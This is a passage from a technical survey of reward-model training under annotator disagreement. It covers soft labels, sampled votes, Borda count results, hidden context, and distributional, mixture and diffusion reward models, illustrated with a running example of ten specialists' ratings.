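Soft labels improved accuracy on ChaosNLI but did not change it significantly on the other two datasets. They reduced the KL divergence on all three. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions calculated from their own figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

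The lower divergence is not surprising, because soft-label training minimizes almost the same quantity. It also can't show that the vote share is the correct target, since the divergence is measured against the vote share. The researchers' other measure, the correlation between the entropy of the classifier's predictions and the entropy of the votes, is more informative because it tests whether the classifier was more uncertain about the items that divided annotators more. Soft-label training raised this correlation from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs, though a correlation of 0.28 still accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

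*Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) compared a classifier trained on the distribution of annotators' votes with one trained on the majority label. The texts were tweets that might contain hate speech, with five annotators each, and possibly abusive conversations with chatbots, with at least three. Thirty-six participants compared the two models' predicted distributions on ten items from each dataset and generally found those of the model trained on vote distributions more reasonable.

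Twenty items is a small test, and the method did poorly on the abuse data, which had only 2,501 training examples. The vote-trained model's cross-entropy on that dataset was 0.89 on its training data and 0.98 on new data, a sign of overfitting. An ensemble of classifiers, each trained on one annotator's labels, had a cross-entropy of 0.68.

### Training on one vote at a time

A developer can aim at the vote share without ever calculating it. Suppose the developer draws one judge at random for each item and uses that judge's choice as an ordinary label. The loss is $-\ln p$ if the judge chose A, which happens with probability $s$, and $-\ln(1-p)$ otherwise. The expected loss is therefore

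$$s\,(-\ln p) + (1-s)\,(-\ln(1-p))$$

which is the soft-label loss. The gradient is $p-1$ or $p$, with an average of $p-s$, as before. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of options. The only difference is extra noise in the gradient. With two options its variance is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.24 for a six-to-four vote and zero for a unanimous one.

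This result matters for reward models because most preference data has a single judgment per pair. If the judges are a random sample of the profession, single votes give the same target, on average, as vote shares. Majority voting changes the target by turning a vote share of 0.6 into 1. Averaged over many pairs, one vote per pair from a randomly drawn specialist therefore reflects the profession's division more faithfully than the majority label from ten specialists.

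The equivalence holds on average, but a network can memorize a single vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on the votes of general annotators in CIFAR-10H. They trained an image classifier on soft labels, on a new vote drawn for each image before every pass through the data, or on the recorded votes in turn, one per pass. To imitate datasets with few judges, they drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and trained only on those. They measured the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the full set of votes on new images, where lower is better.

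| Votes per image | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| One sampled vote per pass | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| Recorded votes in turn | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |

Sampled votes did better than soft labels at every number of votes, but the advantage is small. Each figure averages only five runs, and no individual comparison stays significant after correction for the number of tests. The soft-label score also got worse between 25 and 50 votes, even though the shares became more accurate, so some of these differences are probably noise. With all the votes available and ten runs, the two methods scored about the same, 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for sampled votes, while majority labels scored 0.728. The choice between votes and majority labels therefore matters far more than the choice between soft labels and sampled votes.

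When the researchers gave each image the votes for a different image, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten categories, so the noise alone doesn't help. When they kept each sampled vote for 50 passes before drawing a new one, the cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A preference dataset with one fixed judgment per pair is closer to the second case, at least if the developer trains for many passes.

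### Graded comparisons

A single judge can also supply a soft label by saying how much better one answer is than the other. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives each level of preference a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and uses it as $s$ in the soft-label loss. According to the paper, the developers of Llama 3 instead collected four levels of preference, merged the top two for training and discarded the rest.

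The method relies on one assumption, that the average label over the population equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. The soft-label loss is linear in the label $s$, so every label scale that meets this condition has the same expected loss, and a finer scale only reduces the noise. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, labels of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.16. If judges can also record a tie as 0.5, and 40% do so while 60% prefer A, the average label is still 0.8 but the variance is 0.06.

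Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated labels. They used a strong reward model's scores to calculate a preference probability for each pair in a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, and used these probabilities to generate labels on scales of two, three or five levels. They trained two small language models, a Llama and a Gemma, as reward models on each set of labels and on the exact probabilities. On RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, the Llama model's accuracy was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with two levels to 87.0% with the exact probabilities. On new pairs from the training dataset, both models gained less than one percentage point.

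Adding ties helped less consistently. Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. With a quarter of the data tied, Gemma's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, but Llama's barely changed. With half tied, both models did slightly worse than with no ties. When all the comparisons were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model that gives every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly.

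The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, but human labels may not. Suppose the six specialists who prefer A call it slightly better, scored 0.75, and the four who consider it harmful choose the strongest label against it, scored 0. The average is 0.45, so the soft label favors B even though six of the ten prefer A. A developer might want that result because it gives weight to strong objections, but the vote share for A is 0.6. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population prefers the first answer. That would keep the labels on the right scale if annotators could estimate the percentage, but specialists would then be predicting their colleagues' votes instead of giving a professional opinion.

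### Soft and majority labels in reward models

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss for both. On MultiPref, one of their datasets, they pooled the votes of ordinary and expert annotators, counting slight and clear preferences equally and a tie as half a vote for each side. They removed evenly split pairs, which have a soft label of 0.5 but no majority label, so the test omits the most divided pairs.

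The reward models were tested on RewardBench and on PPE-P, which uses the preferences of people who compared chatbots on a public website. The metrics were accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. The table shows the results on MultiPref for three sizes of Llama model.

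| Model size and label | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, soft | 44.7% | 0.264 | 55.6% | 0.248 |
| 1 billion parameters, majority | 58.6% | 0.310 | 56.2% | 0.288 |
| 3 billion parameters, soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| 3 billion parameters, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| 8 billion parameters, soft | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
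| 8 billion parameters, majority | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, majority labels did better on RewardBench and soft labels did better on PPE-P. The majority-label model's Brier score of 0.295 on PPE-P is worse than the score from always predicting 0.5. With the largest model, soft labels did better on all four measures. With the smallest, the soft-label model scored below chance on RewardBench. This may be because soft labels on contested pairs give a weak signal, which a small model may fail to learn from about 8,000 pairs.

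Results on other data also vary. On HelpSteer3, another set of human preference judgments, soft labels made the 3-billion-parameter model more accurate on both benchmarks, with 79.4% against 77.7% on RewardBench and 60.9% against 60.3% on PPE-P. Its Brier score on PPE-P was above 0.25 with and without soft labels. On HelpSteer2, soft labels made the 8-billion-parameter model more accurate on both benchmarks but worsened its PPE-P Brier score, which was 0.248 against 0.235.

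Soft labels therefore improve calibration in most of these comparisons, but their effect on accuracy depends on the model and the benchmark. The tables don't report variation between runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Fang and colleagues also found that soft labels produced smaller margins than majority labels, as expected from the gradient. They made two passes over each of these datasets, so using one recorded vote per pass, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did, would have covered only two of the four votes on each MultiPref pair.

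### Why one number cannot hold the specialists' votes

A scalar reward model can predict the 0.6 correctly, but it cannot show whether the two answers are nearly equal or one of them divides the profession. A third answer makes the problem visible. Suppose all ten specialists give answer C a 4. The six who gave A a 5 prefer A to C, and the four who gave A a 1 prefer C. All ten prefer C to B, which they rated 3. Each row of the table shows the share of specialists who prefer that answer to each of the others.

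| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (six 5s, four 1s) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (ten 3s) | 0.4 | – | 0 | 0.2 |
| C (ten 4s) | 0.4 | 1 | – | 0.7 |

To match A's two results, a scalar model must put A 0.405 above both B and C. That would give B and C equal rewards, but every specialist prefers C to B, so no set of three rewards fits all the votes. If each pair counts equally, the best fit puts C about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above B. The model then predicts that 58% of specialists prefer C to A, when 60% prefer A.

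### Hidden context

The vote shares don't record which camp each specialist belongs to. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as one case of hidden context. They give each answer $a$ a value $u(a,z)$ that depends on a hidden variable $z$, which might be the judge's identity, the instruction the judge followed, a fact that only the judge could see, or a momentary error. The share of comparisons that A wins is then the share of values of $z$ for which $u(A,z)$ exceeds $u(B,z)$, with ties counting half. A reward model is trained only on that share, so it has to combine the different values of $z$ into one ranking.

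Researchers tested how a reward model is affected when it isn't told which instruction its raters followed. They used a dataset published by Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. They trained three scalar reward models and had each one score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, the model trained only on helpfulness judgments in 52.4%, and the model trained on both, with no record of which instruction applied, in 25.1%. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behavior of a language model trained on them.

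### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a scalar reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a judge prefers an answer to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any reward.

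This follows from the soft-label gradient. Each comparison contributes the predicted share minus the observed share to the gradient with respect to A's reward. At the minimum these differences sum to zero, so A's predicted and observed shares have the same total. In the specialists' example, the fitted model predicts 0.78 for A against B and 0.42 against C, which add up to 1.2, the same as 0.6 plus 0.6. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher observed total. The result still holds when the researchers add a small penalty on large rewards to ensure that a minimum exists.

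The last column of the specialists' table is the Borda count, which ranks C first at 0.7 and A second at 0.6. If the same votes were converted to majority labels, A would win both of its comparisons and C only one, so a model trained on those labels would rank A first. The choice of label can therefore change which answer scores highest, as well as the size of the margins.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without B, specialists would compare only A and C, and A would win with 0.6 of the votes. Adding B, which nobody prefers to C, moves C into first place. Real preference data has about one comparison per answer, so it is further from the theorem's conditions.

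The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six specialists who favor A falsely ranked B above C, C's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and B's would rise to 0.5, leaving A first with 0.6.

### Votes and average benefit

A developer may want the reward to reflect how much good an answer does on average, but the Borda count can rank answers in the opposite order. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but the few who need the grant would benefit greatly from reading about it.

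Suppose that including the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, compared with zero for leaving it out. But 80% of users prefer the answer without the information, so the soft label for including it is 0.2 and the Bradley-Terry margin is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. A model that learns the vote share exactly therefore gives the more beneficial answer the lower reward. The result would be the same if the 20% gained 1,000, because a comparison records only which answer a user prefers.

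The failure can occur even when a majority prefers the better answer. Suppose the specialists' scale went up to 10 and the six who favor A gave it a 10. A's average would be 6.4, against 4 for C, and a majority would still prefer A to C. But the votes would be the same, so C would keep the higher Borda count and the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that in general no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

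They also show that the Borda count instead averages an answer's percentile in each judge's ranking of all the answers. A student who needs the grant can raise the answer at most to the top of their own ranking, however much they stand to gain. This underweights extreme benefits, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. The researchers consider such influence a possible danger of maximizing the average value.

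They ran a simulation to check that trained models behave as the theorem predicts. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every judge valued an option at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half of the judges valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so the average value still equaled the number. An option at 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than one at 0.7 but a lower Borda count (about 0.5 versus 0.8). The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

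The two rankings are certain to agree under three conditions. First, the difference between an answer's value to one judge and its average value must have the same distribution for every answer. Second, that difference must be independent from one answer to another. Third, any lead in average value, however small, must raise the chance of winning above one half. Ordinary noise often meets these conditions, for example when every judge's rating has the same bell-shaped error, but contested answers generally don't. In the grant example, the differences are −2.2 for most users and +8.8 for the rest when the answer includes the information, and zero for all users when it doesn't. The rankings can still agree when the conditions fail. On the original five-point scale, C, A and B have average ratings of 4, 3.4 and 3, the same order as their Borda counts.

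## Reward models that predict a distribution for each answer

A scalar reward model outputs one number for answer A, so it cannot record that six specialists gave it a 5 and four gave it a 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a distribution that describes how the answer's value varies with hidden context, for instance from one judge to the next. More data should make this distribution more accurate but should not shrink it to a point, because it describes variation in the answer's value, not the model's uncertainty.

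Later papers propose other distributions and other ways to fit them. None reports training on a panel of specialists in one field, so the ten specialists remain an illustration here.

### The mean-and-variance loss

The simplest version of DPL outputs two numbers for each answer $a$, a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and treats the answer's value as a draw from the normal distribution (or Gaussian) with those parameters. When a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the loss is

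$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

The fraction is the mean value of $a$ minus that of the other answer, divided by the combined spread of the two, and Φ converts it to the probability that a judge prefers $a$. This is Thurstone's formula with a separate dispersion for each item, except that a neural network computes the means and dispersions from the text. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when the model assigned a low probability to the judge's choice.

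In the specialists' example, A's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.96. The formula then gives A a 0.58 chance of beating B, and the loss is 0.54 when a specialist chooses A and 0.87 when a specialist chooses B. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance is 0.98 and the losses are 0.02 and 3.8, respectively. Over six votes for A and four for B, the average loss is 0.67 with the wide distribution and 1.53 with the narrow one, so training favors the wide one.

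The method needs only ordinary comparisons, and one judgment per pair is enough to calculate the loss. But a single pair's vote share determines only the ratio of the lead to the spread, and Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when DPL recovers the true distribution.

### The categorical loss

The categorical version of DPL avoids the bell curve. Developers choose $n$ evenly spaced score values $u_1 < \dots < u_n$, and the model outputs a probability $p(u_i \mid a)$ for each one. When a judge prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

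$$-\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is greater than $u_j$, 0 if it is smaller and 1/2 if they are equal. The double sum goes through every combination of scores for the two answers, multiplies their probabilities and adds up the combinations in which $a$ wins, counting ties as half.

With the values 1 to 5, a categorical model could give A a probability of 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 1, and give B a probability of 1 on 3. A then scores higher than B with probability 0.6 and lower with probability 0.4, so the model predicts a 0.6 preference for A, which matches the specialists' vote share.

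The loss depends only on the order of the score values. Their even spacing affects the mean and variance that a developer later calculates from the output, but the developer cannot tell from comparisons whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

### Answer A as a bell curve and as a set of probabilities

The table shows the closest fit to the specialists' ratings of answer A that each kind of output allows. All ten specialists rated answer C a 4.

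| Output | What it stores for A | A beats B | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | six 5s, four 1s | 60% | 60% |
| Gaussian | mean 3.4, standard deviation 1.96 | 58% | 38% |
| Categorical | 0.6 on 5, 0.4 on 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Ten quantiles | 1 four times, 5 six times | 60% | 60% |
| Mixture of two narrow Gaussians | weight 0.6 at 5, weight 0.4 at 1 | 60% | 60% |

The Gaussian is centred on 3.4, a score no specialist gave. About 38% of its probability lies between 2 and 4, where there are no ratings, and about 32% lies below 1 or above 5, outside the scale. Its prediction that A beats B 58% of the time looks accurate, but it also predicts that A loses most comparisons with C, when A actually wins most of them.

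A Gaussian model trained on the votes instead of the ratings could match all three pairs, which no scalar model can do. For example, B and C could have means near 3 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, while A has a mean of 8.6 and a standard deviation of 20. The model would then predict that A beats B 61% of the time and C 59% of the time, and that C almost always beats B. But A's mean is now far above C's, although C has the higher average rating, and A's spread is ten times its true size. A model can therefore fit the votes well even if its means and variances don't describe the judges.

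Two-peaked ratings may be common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual helpfulness ratings that paid annotators gave to answers in HelpSteer2. The ratings included both low and high scores for 24% of answers, and formed clusters separated by a gap for 28%. However, small panels exaggerate this pattern. Suppose annotators' ratings of an answer follow a single-peaked distribution, with 40% in the middle, 20% on each neighboring score and 10% on each extreme. If "low" means the bottom two scores and "high" the top two, three random annotators would give both low and high scores 38% of the time. With three to five ratings per answer, many apparent clusters may be due to chance.

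### The r-squared measure

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL in the simulation where half of the judges valued any option from 0.8 upward at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The model received only comparisons, with no record of which kind of judge had made them, but it still gave the options above 0.8 distributions with a high variance. The true standard deviation is zero for every option below 0.8 and equals the option's own number above that.

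To measure hidden context over a whole dataset, the researchers adapted r-squared, which in ordinary regression is the share of variation that the inputs explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathrm{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the average value across answers, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within an answer. If judges never disagree about an answer's value, r-squared is 1. For the true values in the simulation, the two variances are 0.083 and 0.163, which gives an r-squared of 0.34.

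They then trained DPL models on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

| Training data | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness judgments only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the two sets lowered r-squared in both kinds of model, although neither received the instruction that raters had followed. This shows that DPL can detect a strong hidden variable from comparisons alone, but that variable was the labelling instruction, not the judge's identity. Two raters can choose opposite answers without disagreeing if one follows the helpfulness instruction and the other the harmlessness instruction. Because the loss doesn't distinguish between hidden causes, differences between raters would be mixed with raters' mistakes in the remainder that the single-instruction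 models leave unexplained (0.11 and 0.23 in the mean-and-variance models).

R-squared is also hard to interpret in isolation. The categorical model scored 0.53 on harmlessness data alone, the same score as the mean-and-variance model on the combined data, so r-squared is comparable only between models of the same kind. It also depends on which answers are in the dataset. For the specialists' ratings of A, B and C, r-squared is 0.12, because nearly all the variation comes from the disagreement over A. Adding one useless answer that all ten specialists rate 1 raises it to 0.57, although their ratings of A haven't changed.

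The variance of a single answer can be more useful to a developer than the dataset's r-squared. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a user asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful reply a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, a sign that the two objectives conflicted on that answer. The researchers suggest that developers read high-variance answers themselves before deployment. They also tested reward rules that penalize a wide distribution.

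### Matching the shares of five labels

When DPL adds the two variances, or multiplies the two probabilities, it treats the scores of the two answers as independent. That would be right if two separately chosen specialists each scored one answer, but in a real comparison the same person judges both. Suppose answer A′ is a copy of A with a typing error corrected, and every specialist rates it 0.1 higher than A. All ten prefer A′, but an independent Gaussian model with the correct means and variances predicts that only 51% do, because it includes cases where an enthusiast scores A and a critic scores A′.

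Zhang and colleagues changed the Gaussian model to allow for this. They also kept information that the DPL loss discards, namely ties and the difference between a slight and a significant preference. Their model calculates the loss for a pair of answers in three steps:

1. Describe the difference between the two rewards as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$. (The paper prints the mean divided by the standard deviation as a single ratio.) The correlation ρ is high when people who like one answer tend to like the other.
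2. Cut this distribution at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The area between −0.5 and 0.5 is the predicted share of ties. The area from 0.5 to 1.5 is the predicted share of annotators who slightly prefer A, and the area above 1.5 is the share who significantly prefer A. The negative side gives the same two shares for B.
3. Compare the five predicted shares $p_l$ with the shares of annotators $q_l$ who chose each label, using the KL divergence $\sum_l q_l \ln(q_l/p_l)$.

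With only two labels, this would be the soft-label loss minus the entropy of the votes, which doesn't depend on the model. The extra labels also fix the scale of the rewards. In DPL, doubling every mean and standard deviation changes no prediction, but here doubling a lead from 0.4 to 0.8 crosses a threshold and changes the predicted label.

The Gaussian shape still limits how well the model can fit the ratings. Each specialist's ratings of A and B differ by two points, which Zhang and colleagues count as a significant preference, so 60% of specialists significantly prefer A and 40% significantly prefer B. A Gaussian with the specialists' mean and variance predicts 29% and 17%, and assigns the other 55% to ties and slight preferences that no specialist expressed. Training could reduce this error only by making the variance much larger than the ratings imply.

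The correlation is a rough estimate as well. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who recorded a tie, multiplied by a constant of 0, 0.5 or 1 chosen on development data. This works for A and A′ if annotators consider them tied. But ρ can never be negative, and rival schools of thought produce negative correlations. Suppose the six specialists who rate A 5 rate answer D 1, and the other four rate A 1 and D 5. The difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 3.9. No one records a tie, so ρ is 0 and the formula gives 2.8. The model would have to inflate each answer's standard deviation to compensate.

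To keep any predicted share from reaching zero, the researchers also added 0.05 to each of the five shares and rescaled them to sum to 1, so the training prediction for a label stays between 4% and 84%, even when annotators are unanimous. They also replaced Φ with the logistic function, which made training more stable. A logistic distribution with a scale of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the model's σ understates the standard deviation implied by its predictions.

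This method needs several graded judgments on each training pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that it saves money later, because a trained model can flag contested pairs without another panel of annotators. They found that models trained this way flagged such pairs better than models trained with the original DPL loss, though still far from perfectly.

### Predicting the ratings directly

HelpSteer2 annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues could also train a five-way classifier. It outputs a probability for each rating, and its KL divergence loss compares these probabilities with the shares of annotators who gave each rating. For answer A, the target is a probability of 0.4 for a rating of 1 and 0.6 for a rating of 5.

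The output resembles that of the categorical version of DPL, but the classifier learns from ratings instead of comparisons. Ratings show which scores the peaks fall on, whereas comparisons only show which answer ranks higher. Because the classifier fits one answer at a time, training requires no assumption about how two answers' scores are correlated. A developer who uses the two separate distributions to predict a comparison does need that assumption.

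Zhang and colleagues flagged contested answers by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.24 for answer A, close to the maximum of 0.25. It would be zero for an answer with six 4s and four 2s, so the method detects only disputes between the extremes of the scale.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression can also represent several peaks. The quantile at level τ is the score below which a share τ of the scores falls, so the median is the quantile at level 0.5. Nicolai Dorka applied the method to reward models in 2024, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting model as predicting a fixed grid of quantiles.

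The standard loss for a prediction $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ is $\tau(y-q)$ if the observed score $y$ is higher than $q$ and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it is lower. The slope of the average loss in $q$ is the share of scores below $q$ minus $\tau$, so the loss stops falling when that share reaches $\tau$. For answer A, any prediction between 1 and 5 has 40% of the ratings below it. At level 0.2 the loss rises throughout this range, so the best prediction is 1, and at level 0.5 it falls throughout, so the best prediction is 5. A grid of ten levels from 0.05 to 0.95 therefore gives predictions of 1 at four levels and 5 at the other six.

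At level 0.4, every prediction from 1 to 5 has the same loss, so small changes in the data can move the estimate across the whole scale. Wang and colleagues also note that predicted quantiles can cross, so that the model gives a lower score at level 0.6 than at level 0.5, and that the quantiles at the ends of the grid are unstable. A grid that starts at 0.05 can miss a minority smaller than one judge in twenty.

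A single Gaussian cannot represent a distribution with several peaks, but a categorical output or a quantile grid can, as answer A shows. Wang and colleagues go too far when they claim that existing distributional heads cannot do this. Categorical outputs and quantile grids are limited by their resolution and stability.

### A mixture of Gaussians

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines several Gaussians. The method shares only its name with the PRISM ratings dataset. Its reward model adds several small components, eight in the main analysis, on top of a frozen language model. Each component outputs a mean and standard deviation for an answer. Another small network, the router, weights the components based on the prompt and any added context.

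The researchers train the components first, with equal weights. For component $k$, the probability that a judge prefers the winning answer $w$ to the losing answer $l$ is approximately

$$P_k = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\frac{\mu_k(w)-\mu_k(l)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\left(\sigma_k(w)^2+\sigma_k(l)^2\right)}}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the lead divided by a number that grows with the component's uncertainty. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability across components. A component trained alone would learn most from the judgments it gets most wrong. Here each component's gradient is also multiplied by its share of the total probability, so a component learns little from a judgment it gives a very low probability. If two components have equal standard deviations, one that gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.01 receives a gradient about 25 times smaller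 than one that gives it 0.5. Components that strongly favor opposite answers can therefore keep their preferences without anyone labeling which judgments belong to which component.

The researchers then freeze the components and train only the router. The predicted probability is now

$$P(w \succ l) = \sum_k \sum_m \pi_k \pi_m \,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_k(w)-\mu_m(l)}{\sqrt{\sigma_k(w)^2+\sigma_m(l)^2}}\right)$$

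where $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, and the researchers add a tiny constant under the square root for stability. The sum pairs each component's score for the winner with every component's score for the loser. Zhou and colleagues justify this by arguing that one prompt may call for several criteria at once. If the components stand for groups of judges, however, the formula brings back DPL's independence assumption. Let one component with weight 0.6 score A at 5 and its corrected copy A′ at 5.1, and let another with weight 0.4 score them at 1 and 1.1. Both groups prefer A′, but with narrow Gaussians the formula predicts only 76%, because it also compares the critics' score for A′ with the enthusiasts' score for A. Using the same component on both sides of each comparison would give nearly 100%.

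After training, Zhou and colleagues labelled the components by testing them on different attributes. Some did best on humor and storytelling, others on factual accuracy and rigor, and one did fairly well on everything. On a dataset with deliberately reversed preferences, the components split into two groups with strongly opposed rankings.

### Generating samples of reward

Wang and colleagues instead train a network to generate possible scores using diffusion, a technique best known from image generation. The network learns to remove random noise from data and can then turn pure noise into new samples that resemble the data.

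During training, the researchers take a recorded score $r_0$, mix it with random noise ε and ask the network to predict the noise:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the step $t$ rises, so later steps contain more noise. The network also receives a summary of the prompt and answer from a frozen language model. The loss is the squared error in the predicted noise. To score an answer, the network starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of ten steps. Wang and colleagues draw 32 samples this way and average them when they need a single reward.

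If developers trained such a network on the specialists' individual ratings of A, each rating would be one example. When the value is very noisy, it is hard to tell whether the original score was a 5 or a 1, so the best guess is near the average. As the noise decreases, a value closer to 5 probably came from a 5, so the network moves it toward 5. With enough data, about 60% of the samples would end near 5 and the rest near 1. The method doesn't need a list of score values, a grid or a fixed number of peaks.

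The published sampling procedure departs from this ideal. At each step the network predicts the noise with and without the summary of the answer, and the procedure multiplies the difference by 7. A multiplier of 1 would give samples from the distribution that the network learned. A larger multiplier pushes the samples toward whatever distinguishes this answer from answers in general, so the shares near 5 and 1 may not be 0.6 and 0.4 even if the network learned those shares exactly.

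Preference comparisons contain no scores to add noise to, so Wang and colleagues assign a target score of 0.5 to the preferred answer and −0.5 to the rejected one. If six specialists prefer A to B and four prefer B, these targets create two peaks for both answers, even though all ten specialists gave B a 3. Two nearly identical bland answers with the same vote would get the same two peaks. The assigned scores show which answer was preferred, but the distance between them is a constant that the researchers chose.

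Wang and colleagues add a Bradley-Terry loss, which has the opposite effect. They compute the loss for individual score estimates and average the results, whereas a fully distributional method would average the probabilities before computing the loss. They prove that their version is an upper bound on the distributional loss, but the two can favor differently shaped distributions. For the specialists' own scores, with A at 5 or 1 and B at 3, the distributional loss averaged over the six-to-four vote is 0.674, almost the same as the 0.673 of a scalar model with the best margin. Their version gives 1.087 for the two-peaked distribution and 0.673 for the scalar, so it penalizes the spread that the model is supposed to learn.

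On RewardBench v2, a newer version of the benchmark, the accuracy of the model trained on ratings rose from 56.5% with one sample to 65.6% with 32, while that of the model trained on comparisons rose only from 64.4% to 65.7%. Samples from the model trained on comparisons may therefore differ little from their average.

### Disagreement and the model's own doubt

A distribution of scores can also describe the model's own uncertainty. An ensemble, for example, is a set of reward models or scoring heads trained on the same judgments from different random starting points. Its members differ most on unfamiliar answers, where the training data constrains them least. If a thousand specialists split six to four in favor of answer A, every member should learn the 0.6, and their scores would barely vary even though the specialists disagree.

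Repeated verdicts from a language model acting as a judge form a different kind of distribution. Wang and colleagues collected 100 scores for one contested answer from three models. Their diffusion model's scores formed several separate groups, and a scalar model gave the same score every time. A judge that writes out its reasoning gave scores with one sharp peak, which varied only because of randomness in generating text. This single example shows only that the diffusion model can produce separate groups of scores.

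PRISM is meant to represent both kinds of uncertainty at once. Zhou and colleagues use the distance between components to represent valid disagreement, and each component's standard deviation to represent what they call epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as low-conviction judgments due to ambiguity or lack of expertise, which is a judge's uncertainty, but they test it on unfamiliar data, which concerns the model's uncertainty. The average standard deviation was about 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, whose data they had used in training.

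The increase suggests that the standard deviation responds to unfamiliarity, but the researchers' derivation shows that it also responds to disagreement. When a judge's choice contradicts a component's prediction, the gradient raises the component's standard deviation, whether the cause is thin data, a mistake or a specialist with a different view. A larger standard deviation weakens the influence of similar judgments on the component's mean. For the same prediction error, the gradient for a component's means is about a fifth as large when both standard deviations are at the maximum of 5 as when both are at the minimum of 0.3. If no other component has learned the dissenting specialists' preference, their votes may appear as uncertainty instead of as a second peak.

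### Whose spread the training data contain

A model can reproduce only the variation in its training data, and the sources of that variation differ widely between these methods.

| Method | Training judgments | Main source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| DPL on Anthropic's combined data | Comparisons under two instructions | The instruction |
| Label shares and five-way classifier | Four votes per pair, or three to five ratings per answer | The annotator |
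| PRISM | Public comparisons, some labelled by attribute or scenario | The criterion |
| Diffusion model on ratings | One set of attribute scores per answer | Different scores for similar answers |
| Diffusion model on comparisons | One invented score per answer in each pair | Which answer won |

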